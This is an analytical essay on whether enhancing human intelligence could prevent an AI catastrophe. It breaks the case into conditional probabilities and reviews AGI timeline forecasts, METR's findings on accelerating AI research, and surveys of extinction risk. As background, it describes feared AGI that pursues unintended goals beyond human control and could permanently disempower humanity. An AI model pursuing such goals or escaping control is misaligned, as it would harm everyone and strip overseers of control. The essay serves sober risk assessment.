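# Multiplying the probabilities in the argument that human enhancement will avert AI catastrophe

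## The argument that smarter humans could prevent an AI catastrophe

Human intelligence enhancement is the use of biological or technical methods to raise people's ability to solve problems, for instance by choosing or editing the genes of future children or by altering the brains of adults. People defend it for ordinary reasons, such as faster progress in medicine. A fairly small group of researchers and writers who fear advanced AI defend it because they think that people of present-day ability will probably fail to make such AI safe, and that much smarter people might succeed.

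They are worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outdo humans at essentially all intellectual work. They fear that an AGI would pursue goals its makers never intended and that nobody could stop it. The alignment problem is the task of getting an AI to pursue the intended goals. Failing to solve it could cause an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Such a loss would include a world in which people survive but can never regain control of their future.

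Opinions on the danger differ widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for two decades, is near the pessimistic end. *The Problem* (2025) reports that MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not intervene aggressively and soon. The best-known advocates of enhancement as a remedy come from MIRI's circle.

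### The case as its holders make it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they begin by saying that alignment does not look unsolvable to them, but does look far beyond today's researchers, who also cannot tell when they have failed. They compare this to alchemists repeatedly fooling themselves into thinking they could turn lead into gold, even though believing this wrongly ought to feel different from knowing how to do it. Chemistry got past this because a failed experiment did little harm and the next person could try something else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect no such second chance with an AI that is smarter than its makers.

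Yudkowsky and Soares think extra intelligence would mainly help people judge their own ideas better. They imagine that people "one or two steps" beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might catch themselves rationalising, and might reach the point where every plan they expected to work did. They cite Einstein as evidence that a mind can get a hard thing right with little help from experiment, since he worked out general relativity long before anyone could check it against clocks on satellites. One physicist who was right on thin evidence is weak support for the idea that a slightly better physicist would be right reliably, though Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that this might happen.

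Proponents of human enhancement argue against relying on AI to prevent an AI catastrophe. They say an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and those researchers could not check its answer. They consider humans, by contrast, "pre-aligned" because a modestly smarter person still has a human brain and human emotions. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) disputes this view.

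Yudkowsky and Soares say that the plan would require many enhanced researchers working for years or decades, and that these researchers would lose a race against companies building AGI. "It's not a plan that can run alongside AI development," they write, so the first step is to shut that development down. Even then, they are very uncertain whether enhancement would work, but they argue that it is a highly leveraged option that deserves more investment than it gets. In a companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they call it "one of the most hopeful strategies available" and add that smarter people might also help in other ways, such as by designing better treaties.

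Tsvi Benson-Tilsen puts the argument more strongly. He spent about a decade on alignment research, much of it at MIRI, and came to think that putting more resources into the problem was achieving almost nothing. He now works on enhancement. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he wrote that he personally believed it was "the only way forward for humanity". He explains why most plainly in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification. Nobody knows how to align AGI, he writes, or how to stop research on it permanently, or how to persuade nearly everyone to leave it alone for a century, and in each case people lack the right idea. If he is right, hiring more researchers of ordinary brilliance helps only a little, and it would be better to make people smarter.

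He admits that he believes enhancement would help partly because Yudkowsky says so, so their agreement counts for less than two independent opinions would. His *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) lists many ways enhancement could make matters worse, and he says some of them give him real pause.

The two place different emphasis on the halt, though Benson-Tilsen agrees that a pause in AI development comes first. Writing as TsviBT (2026), he made his case to potential donors in *New cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how charity can do the most good. He argued that a pause gives people time, but that "in the long run, you still need an out", and that enhancement is one. He also thinks that nobody should be more than 80 percent sure of AGI within 15 years, which leaves enhancement some value with or without a pause. He estimates that having the out in 40 years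 instead of 50 would cut existential risk by "a percentage point or something", a figure that depends on how he distributes the probability of AGI's arrival over the coming decades.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn, planned to give $2 million to $4 million in 2026 for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", partly on the grounds that enhancement would let humans keep pace with AI. Benson-Tilsen signed up to help recommend where the money goes.

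### How much smarter, by what route, and how soon

Strong enhancement means raising intelligence enough to produce many people at or beyond the level of today's most capable thinkers. In 2024, Benson-Tilsen called for many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that would occur by chance about once in a trillion births. With the usual 15 IQ points per standard deviation, that is a score of 205, which no test can measure. By 2026 he was describing a gain of 30 or 50 points, enough to take someone from average to genius or from genius to world-class genius.

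The targets of 150 and 205 are closer than they look if enough parents take part. Suppose a million children had an average IQ of 150 and varied as much as people do now. If the bell curve held that far out, roughly 120 of them would reach 205. Strong enhancement therefore depends on how many people are enhanced as well as how many points each gains.

Parents can already buy the weakest form of enhancement, embryo selection. In vitro fertilisation usually gives a couple several embryos. A laboratory reads the DNA of each and adds up the small effects of many genetic variants into a predicted score, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) describes a startup whose model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, though professional critics dispute the accuracy of such predictions. Even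 if the projection is accurate, 14 points falls well short of strong enhancement.

A laboratory could go further by repeating the selection over several generations of cells before any child is born, which is called iterated embryo selection, or by editing many variants in a stem cell and growing an embryo from the result. Some enthusiasts hope these methods will produce IQs in the 300s. In 2024, Benson-Tilsen identified epigenetics as the main obstacle. Even a cell with the right genes will not develop into a healthy baby unless those genes carry the right chemical marks, and nobody fully understood how to set them.

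Methods for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but he rates them lower. Editing genes in an adult brain comes too late to change the effects of genes that act during development, so his optimistic upper limit on the gain is two or three standard deviations. Linking distant brain regions with electrodes would probably take more than a million connections to make a major difference. Implants at the time offered fewer than ten thousand, and the electrodes tended to kill neurons where they went in.

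The favoured routes begin with an embryo, which has to grow up before it can contribute to research. Riccardo Zucco, replying to Benson-Tilsen on the forum, estimated that this would take 20 to 25 years from birth. Benson-Tilsen preferred 15 to 20, citing von Neumann, who was doing significant mathematics at around 20. Neither estimate includes the time needed to make the technique work. MIRI wrote in 2025 that it would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. If MIRI and either forum estimate are right, enhancement can matter only with a halt to AI development or a good deal of luck.

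### Plausible steps and an improbable whole

The argument has roughly four steps: AI would otherwise end in existential catastrophe, strong enhancement is possible and somebody achieves it, the enhanced children grow up before AGI arrives, and their work then changes the outcome. A sympathetic reader may find each step plausible, but accepting each one separately is far from believing all four together. If each step has a 60 percent chance, the whole has a 13 percent chance. With eight such steps, the chance drops below 2 percent. Zucco makes the same objection informally when he calls this "a highly indirect strategy", and he would rather the money went directly to alignment.

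The multiplication is sound only if each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps holding. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. Suppose a traveller's first train is on time on 80 percent of days, and when it is, she makes her connection 90 percent of the time. The chance that the train is on time and she makes the connection is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. When the train is late, she still makes the connection 20 percent of the time, so her overall success rate is 76 percent. Multiplying 0.8 by 76 percent instead of 90 percent would give the wrong answer, because the 76 percent includes days when the train is late.

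Likewise, the chance that enhanced adults would solve alignment has to be judged for worlds in which they had time to grow up, which may well be worlds with a halt in place and calmer conditions for research. Each such probability is a factor in the argument, and the product of the factors is how much the action lowers the chance of existential catastrophe.

An action can be worth taking even if the product of the probabilities is small, because the stakes also matter. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A driver who skips a $4 parking fee and has a 10 percent chance of a $60 fine faces an expected cost of $6, so paying the fee is the better choice, even though she would avoid the fine nine times out of ten. About eight billion people are alive, so an action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000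 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. This reasoning can make an action that will probably fail look like an excellent use of money.

It can also make nonsense look like an excellent use of money. Most people see that an email promising $10 million for a $50 fee does not become a better offer when the sender changes the sum to $10 billion, because they believe the promise less as it grows. Philosophers call a harder version of this case Pascal's mugging, which Bostrom (2009) told as a dialogue. A man demands Blaise Pascal's wallet in a dark alley, then finds that he has forgotten to bring a gun. He offers instead to take the wallet now and bring back double its contents tomorrow. Pascal declines. The mugger raises the offer to ten times the contents, then to two thousand times, but Pascal, like the reader of the email, trusts him less as the sum rises.

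Then the mugger claims to have magical powers. Pascal allows one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man has them and would keep any promise he made, however extravagant. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for the 10 livres in his wallet. The money is worth one happy day to Pascal, so he would give up one day for an expected gain of 100. He hands over the wallet because he is committed to maximising expected value, sets no upper limit on how much a good outcome can count, and can find no error in the calculation. His mistake, if he made one, was to name a probability that covered every possible promise before the mugger had chosen what to offer.

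Yudkowsky, who now recommends enhancement, named the puzzle. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), he imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to kill a number of simulated people too large to write out with all the atoms in the known universe. A very short sentence can name such a number, so the size of a threat can grow far faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky would not pay. "I'd sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'," he wrote, though he conceded that he could not satisfactorily explain where the reasoning went wrong.

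A Pascal's mugging does not require magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the philosopher Balfour describes a stranger in a pub who asks for a pint, relying only on plausible facts about the long-term future and a minute chance that an everyday act might affect it. This is uncomfortably close to how people argue for work on existential risk. But a mugging requires a very small probability as well as enormous stakes. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, people overlook this and apply the label to any gamble with a huge prize.

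The stakes of human enhancement are certainly high. Whether the argument for it resembles Pascal's predicament depends on where the chance of success lies between 13 percent, which would be nothing like that predicament, and one in 10 quadrillion, which would be exactly like it. Examining the factors one at a time lets a reader judge how large their product is, which factors it depends on most, and which rules for deciding under uncertainty would support acting on a probability of that size.

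## Writing the argument as a chain of conditional probabilities

Before multiplying probabilities, a forecaster has to specify the action and what would happen without it. The event to estimate is "this programme brings strong enhancement forward by ten years" rather than "strong enhancement exists", because only the first is something a programme could cause. Parents already pay for embryo selection, and laboratories study stem cells and gene editing for medical reasons, so if strong enhancement is possible, somebody may well develop it eventually, even without money from donors worried about AI.

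The same is true of most research. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that if nobody funds a piece of work now, somebody usually does it later. Funding it now provides the use of the answer for the years in between. The marginal effect of an enhancement programme is the difference between getting enhancement earlier and getting it later. This is usually much smaller than the total effect, which is the difference between having enhancement and never having it.

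Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, faced a related problem in *Returns to Life Sciences Funding*. He estimated very roughly that cancer research costs about $2,800 per year of life gained, and warned that the figure applied only to the average dollar spent. He had found no study that estimated what one more dollar would achieve.

### The value of ten years

Benson-Tilsen's *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) estimates the benefit of starting *n* years sooner on a plan that would stop AGI from destroying the world. His answer is roughly *f* × *n*, where *f* is the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe around the time the plan would finish. The head start matters only if the catastrophe would happen between the earlier and later finishing dates. With or without the head start, the plan would come too late to stop an earlier catastrophe and in time to stop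 a later one.

Nobody knows how long such a plan would take, so he averages over the possible durations. For each duration, he works out the chance that AGI arrives between the two finishing dates, weights that chance by how likely the duration is, and adds up the results. In his example, the plan is to enhance people and have them solve alignment. For the first 20 years after the technique exists, they have no chance of succeeding. They then have to complete ten successive stages of research, averaging two years each. AGI has about a 5 percent chance of arriving in any given year. On these assumptions, having the technique in 10 years instead of 20 lowers the chance of catastrophe by 3.2 percentage points.

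That would be a very large effect for one project, and Benson-Tilsen says the estimate should be lowered. He had assumed that AGI is certain to end in ruin unless the plan succeeds, and that the enhanced researchers will succeed if they have enough time. He also grants that speeding up such a plan by 5 or 10 years may be implausible. He later called some of the model's background assumptions "rather questionable" on the forum, where he writes as TsviBT. The standard example has a separate factor for each of the two assumptions and for the speed-up.

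### The standard example

A programme makes enhanced adults available in year 40 instead of year 50, which are the dates in Benson-Tilsen's forum post. The amount by which it lowers the chance of existential catastrophe is

**product = W × c × s × m**

| Factor | The chance that... | Given that... | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | AGI arrives between year 40 and year 50 | (nothing earlier in the chain) | depends on the forecast |
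| c | AGI ends in existential catastrophe without enhanced people | AGI arrives in those years | 0.5 |
| s | the programme achieves the ten-year gain | both of the above | 0.3 |
| m | enhanced people turn catastrophe into survival, after subtracting any harm they do | all of the above | 0.2 |

The inputs are illustrative. The last three multiply to 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03, so the programme would lower the chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points even if AGI were certain to arrive in the window. If W were 10 percent, the reduction would be 0.3 percentage points. Multiplying Benson-Tilsen's 3.2 percentage points by the same 0.03 gives about 0.1 percentage points, or one chance in a thousand.

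The standard example treats research time more crudely than his model does. The enhanced adults would have barely started work if AGI arrived in year 41 but would have nine years of work behind them if it arrived in year 49, so m has to be an average over the whole window. The formula also counts no benefit from the programme if AGI arrives in year 51, although the enhanced researchers would then have had eleven years to prepare, compared with one year if it arrived in year 41.

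A forecaster makes a much larger mistake if she forgets the comparison with year 50 and replaces W with the chance that AGI arrives at any time after year 40. She then credits the programme with enhanced people who would have been at work anyway. If AGI has a steady 5 percent chance of arriving each year, her answer is two and a half times too big. At 1 percent a year it is more than ten times too big, because most of the probability then lies beyond year 50. If she also replaces s, at 0.3, with the chance that anyone ever achieves strong enhancement, at 0.8, the combined error is nearly sevenfold at 5 percent a year and about 28-fold at 1 percent.

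### Conditioning each factor on the ones before it

Written out for three steps, the rule that gave the train traveller her 72 percent is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the upright bar means "given". The steps can come in any order. Following the order of events usually makes the questions easier to answer, but the standard example departs from it by putting c before s. This makes it plain that m concerns only worlds that were heading for catastrophe.

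Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) shows the method at work. He split the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. His figures were 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 5 percent. (He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.)

His third premise is that safe versions of these systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. He gave this a 40 percent probability, assuming the second premise, that people will have strong incentives to build such systems. In a shorter version of the argument, he left out the premise about incentives. The wording of the third premise hardly changed, but he lowered its probability to 35 percent because it was no longer conditional on strong incentives. He reasoned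 that without them, an unsafe system is less likely to look worth deploying.

In the enhancement argument, bad conditioning can cause a larger error than that. Suppose alignment is easy enough for ordinary researchers to solve in half the worlds where AGI arrives in the window, and they do solve it there, but it is too hard for them in the other half, so c is 0.5. Enhanced researchers would solve it in all of the easy worlds and one in five of the hard ones, so their overall chance of solving alignment is 60 percent. A careless forecaster multiplies 0.6 by c to get 0.3. But enhanced researchers change the outcome only in the hard worlds, so the right calculation is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Her answer is three times too high, even though both of the probabilities she used are correct.

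### Counting everything once

Many published estimates of AI risk are unsuitable as values for c because they already include the chance that AGI arrives by some date. Carlsmith's 5 percent, for example, includes his 65 percent chance that building the systems he worries about will be possible and affordable by 2070. Multiplying his 5 percent by W would count the uncertainty about timing twice. Dividing by 0.65 to remove that premise gives about 8 percent, which is closer to what c means, though it still covers different years and a somewhat different kind of AI.

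The opposite mistake is to treat one way of succeeding as a requirement. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes how in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver multiplied the probabilities of six stages and gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. The sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, which never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates.

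For enhancement, the optional step is solving alignment. Most advocates hope that enhanced people would solve it, but *HIA and X-risk part 1* describes other ways they might prevent a catastrophe. If millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases, the main public argument for building AGI would be much weaker. And if many people who were clearly smarter than AI developers said that AGI must not be built, the developers would find it harder to keep up their morale.

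Probabilities for alternatives like these should be added. Suppose enhanced people would solve alignment in 15 percent of the worlds otherwise heading for catastrophe, and in another 10 percent would fail to solve it but keep a ban on AGI in force. They would then avert catastrophe in 25 percent of those worlds. A forecaster who treated both achievements as necessary and multiplied the two percentages would get 1.5 percent.

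The 25 percent is still too high for m, because enhanced people could also cause a catastrophe. Benson-Tilsen accepts as valid the objection that many of them would go to work on building AGI. This harm is easy to overlook, since it can fall in worlds that would otherwise have been safe, and m seems to concern only the others. To include it, let *a* be the chance that enhanced people save a world heading for catastrophe, and *b* the chance that they ruin one that was not. The net benefit is then c × *a* − (1 − c) × *b*, and dividing this by c gives the value of m:

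m = *a* − *b* × (1 − c) / c

With c at 0.5, the two kinds of world are equally common, so m is *a* − *b*. If *a* is 0.25 and *b* is 0.05, m is 0.2, as in the standard example. If c is only 0.1 and *a* and *b* stay the same, there are nine safe worlds for every doomed one, so m falls to −0.2 and the programme raises the chance of catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe therefore cannot lower c in the formula without also recalculating m.

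### Whose act the calculation judges

The standard example concerns a whole programme, which nobody can decide to carry out alone. Donors, scientists, regulators and parents would all have to take part, so each group could truthfully say that the programme would fail without it. If each group then claimed the entire product of the probabilities as its own contribution, the claims would add up to four times what the programme achieved.

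Nuño Sempere discusses this problem in *Shapley values* (2019). An agent's counterfactual impact is the value of the world with that agent minus its value without them. If saving one life requires all four parties involved, each has a counterfactual impact of one life. By contrast, Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so the world would still have had it if either had never lived, and each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides the total among the participants. It gives a quarter of a life to each of the four parties and half of calculus to each mathematician.

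He also thinks people should choose their projects this way. If Alice and Bob have $1,000 each, they can together fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of good, or each can fund a $1,000 project worth 10. When they share the big project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, which looks better than 10, although the two small projects would have produced 20 in total. Each person's Shapley value for the big project is only 7.5, so if they go by Shapley value, both choose the small ones.

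This is good advice if Alice and Bob both follow it. But if Bob has already committed his money to the big project, Alice produces 15 units by joining him and only 10 by going her own way, so using the Shapley value would lead her to the worse choice. Dividing credit is useful when donors decide together, but a donor who cannot influence the others should consider what difference her own money would make.

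Unlike a donor, a government may be able to halt AI development as well as pay for enhancement, and the two policies interact. A halt could delay AGI past year 40, which makes the window more likely to matter, or until long after year 50, which makes it less likely to matter. The value of adding enhancement to a halt is the value of both policies together minus the value of the halt alone. A donor with no say over a halt has to treat it as one of the uncertainties in W.

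To scale the product down to one donor, it helps to know how much sooner a given sum of money would bring a solution. Cotton-Barratt estimates that an extra dollar spent today brings a solution forward by 1/R years, where R is the field's annual spending in dollars when the solution arrives. He assumes that other funders do not react, but they might take a new donation as a sign that the field is promising, or decide that it no longer needs their money.

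If the field would be spending $100 million a year when the technique arrived, an extra $1 billion would bring it forward by ten years. This estimate applies a rule meant for small sums to a large one, and ten times the money rarely makes biological research go ten times as fast. An extra $1 million would bring the technique forward by a hundredth of a year, or about four days. If AGI is about equally likely to arrive at any point in the window, and the other factors stay the same, the $1 million donation has a thousandth of the effect of the $1 billion programme. With W at 10 percent, the smaller donation's effect is three chances in a million.

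The donor also pays a thousandth of the cost, so the expected benefit per dollar is the same for her as for the programme. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore reach the same verdict on both, but someone who ignores very small probabilities might approve of the programme and yet advise each of the thousand donors who could fund it not to give.

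## Estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is, and when

In the standard example, W is the chance that AGI arrives in the window, and c is the chance that it then leads to catastrophe if there are no enhanced people. Neither factor has anything to do with biology, and nobody can measure either. A forecaster has to estimate them from surveys, individual experts and the recent pace of AI progress, and most of what she finds will be about a slightly different question from hers.

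### When experts expect AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports AGI forecasts made in April and May 2026 by a standing panel of more than 300 AI experts and about 60 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

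The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, someone who shares all the median expert's answers gives AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and a 50 percent chance by about 2057.

People who work on existential risk expect AGI much sooner than the expert panel does. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from that field answered a survey before a summit. Their median date for a 50 percent chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of their answers ran from 2031 to 2036. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. That includes manual jobs, and several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for computer work alone, so an easier definition does not explain why their dates were so much earlier than the panel's. Selection probably explains some of the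 gap, since a person who expects AGI in 2080 has less reason to work on AI safety.

In other forecasts, the definition of general AI matters a great deal. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in February 2028 and "general AI" in July 2033. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* found that most respondents expected "AGI-like systems" within a few years, but that term could cover either kind of AI.

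### Whether the forecasters have been too slow

Experts' forecasts have also changed quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that AI researchers' median date for "high-level machine intelligence" moved 13 years earlier between surveys in 2022 and 2023.

The expert panel's 2026 survey had the same problem. The institute asked for the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

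Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Other assessments were more favorable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast about right for a test of AI research engineering and a test of advanced mathematics, but 20 percentage points too low for a cybersecurity test. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 169 people's 2022 answers to 38 questions about AI and other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate.

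This is a reason to move the panel's dates somewhat earlier. It is only weak evidence about the years that matter in the standard example, because we can learn little about the 2060s from wrong forecasts of next year's benchmarks.

### Evidence that progress is accelerating

If AI is already speeding up its own development, even the corrected forecasts may give dates that are too late. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for signs of this. It examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

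That figure comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the central estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

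Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does the research even faster. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

METR measured speed, but an arrival date also depends on how much work remains. Suppose a forecaster thought AGI was 12 years away at the old pace. If the doubling lasts and applies to all the remaining work, she should now expect AGI in 6 years. With METR's lowest figure, she should expect it in about 11 years, and with its highest, about 4. But if nobody knows how to specify most of that work, faster progress on well-specified tasks may not bring AGI much closer.

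### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, discussed this possibility with Robert Wiblin in July 2026, four months before METR's assessment appeared. He thinks the prospects for self-improvement depend largely on whether AI advances through many small adjustments, each kept if it helps, or through rare creative ideas. In the first case, he thinks growth could be explosive. Overall, he considers an explosion unlikely but credible.

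Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. He defines it as systems that could take over the world and that have at least doubled the speed of scientific progress. He describes this as "the deadline for alignment", so his date fits the enhancement argument better than one that depends on how many jobs AI can do. He also expects raw intelligence to arrive before competence at senior jobs. He suggests that a new superintelligence would be like a brilliant new graduate, and might need between six months and 20 years to learn what experienced people know. That could slow the transformation of the economy, but an AI might be dangerous well before it could do senior jobs well.

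He is too uncertain about timing to rule out transformative AI within nine months. He adds that this uncertainty does not justify planning around whichever date is most convenient, which for advocates of enhancement is a late one.

Benson-Tilsen's more theoretical argument is that the first AGI will probably require several major new ideas about intelligence, which a small number of deep thinkers have to find, often one after another. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, has argued that the chance of AGI per year is unusually high at present because companies are multiplying the computing power they use so fast that they are likely to pass whatever amount AGI needs soon. Benson-Tilsen replies that this works only if all the necessary ingredients are growing at that rate, and original thinking about intelligence is not.

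He also doubts the argument that AGI must be close because nobody can see an obstacle to it. Even if nothing prevents AGI, somebody has to know how to build it, just as somebody has to know how to build a bridge that holds weight. He is equally doubtful that AI lacks only one thing, such as memory or the ability to learn continually, because the first working version of an idea is seldom the most powerful.

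He made this case well before METR's assessment, which is directly relevant to it. If AI can do original research, what he thought was scarce may soon be plentiful. But METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, while he is talking about questions nobody has framed yet. He admits that he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires, which counts against confidence in a late date as much as in an early one.

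### Turning a date into a yearly chance

To find W, a forecaster needs the hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If the rate is a steady *h*, the chance of still having no AGI after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The median is the point at which this falls to one half. W is the chance of having no AGI after 40 years minus the chance of having none after 50:

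W = (1 − *h*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *h*)⁵⁰

| Hazard rate | Median wait | W |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 34 years | 8% |
| 5% a year | 14 years | 5% |
| 10% a year | 7 years | 1% |
| 20% a year | 3 years | 1 in 8,400 |
| 30% a year | 2 years | 1 in 1.6 million |

W doesn't get much larger than 8 percent at any steady rate. As the rate drops below about 2 percent a year, W falls again because AGI becomes more likely to arrive after year 50. Raising the rate from 10 to 20 percent a year makes the median forecast less than four years earlier but W about 80 times smaller.

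The expert panel's answers imply that, for most of the century, AGI has roughly a 2 to 3 percent chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. Counting from 2026, they imply about a 7 percent chance that it arrives between 2066 and 2076. Ord's median implies an annual chance of between 5 and 6 percent, and the median from the 59 people at the summit implies a little over 9 percent. Benson-Tilsen's upper limit, an 80 percent chance of AGI within 15 years, implies about 10 percent a year.

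A steady rate is a simplification. A pause in AI development would lower the rate for a time, and the acceleration that METR describes would raise it. Uncertainty about the rate also affects W. Suppose a forecaster thinks the rate is equally likely to be 20 percent or 2 percent. Her median is about eight years, the same as for a steady 8 percent, but her W is 4 percent instead of 2 percent. If AGI has not arrived after 40 years, she will be almost certain that the lower rate was correct.

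The median is therefore a poor guide to W, and someone who expects AGI very soon may still see a real chance that it arrives in the distant future. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, is an extreme case. In early 2026 he gave superintelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and another 10 percent chance of arriving after 2195.

### How likely catastrophe is once AGI arrives

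In May and June 2026, the panel of experts and superforecasters estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The 10 percent estimate is therefore closer to c.

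The panel's answer still differs from the probability of existential catastrophe. Humanity could probably recover from a disaster that killed a tenth of people, so 10 percent is too high as an estimate of existential catastrophe. But the panel's answer also leaves out cases where an AI takes permanent control without killing anyone, which would destroy most of humanity's prospects.

The 59 people at the summit estimated something broader, the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause. Their median estimate was 25 percent and their mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the estimates fell between 14 and 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10 percent and thought disempowerment was more likely, but added that a world where humans had lost power might not be bad. Some of the risk that person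 estimated would not count as catastrophe under the definition used in the standard example.

Participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed even more widely. Seven put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. Among the others, the middle 90 percent of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

Individual estimates by well-known researchers attract more attention than any survey. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also thinks the chance of extinction is at least 10 percent and calls that "ridiculously high". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers are not based on data. She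 also gets the date of the Anthropic estimate wrong, giving it as a chance of destruction by 2030, although a decade from 2026 ends in 2036.

Some surveys don't ask for probabilities. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* reports that the answers suggested the existential threat was not their main worry. This is consistent with the expert panel, because a researcher can believe in a 5 percent chance of disaster late in the century and still worry more about something happening now.

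Whether enhancement appears to reduce risk can depend on which of these sources is used. In the earlier illustration, enhanced people saved 25 percent of the worlds heading for catastrophe and ruined 5 percent of the others. With those figures, the programme reduces risk only if c is above one in six. It would therefore reduce risk at the summit's median of 25 percent but increase it at the expert panel's 10 percent.

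### The risk that would be left

None of these figures can be used directly in the formula, because c concerns AGI that arrives at least 40 years from now. People who give a headline estimate normally allow for the safety work they expect others to do, but someone who expects AGI in 2033 has allowed for only seven years of that work.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives several reasons to think that later AGI would be safer. Governments and donors would have more time to notice the danger and spend money on reducing it, and research would have advanced. Forethought, which studies how the world might prepare for advanced AI, also expects that AI would improve more gradually once it could do its own research, giving institutions more time to react. Any one project would then have less risk left to remove. On the other hand, today's models learn from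 human writing, which may make it easier to teach them human values, and the AI of the 2060s may work quite differently.

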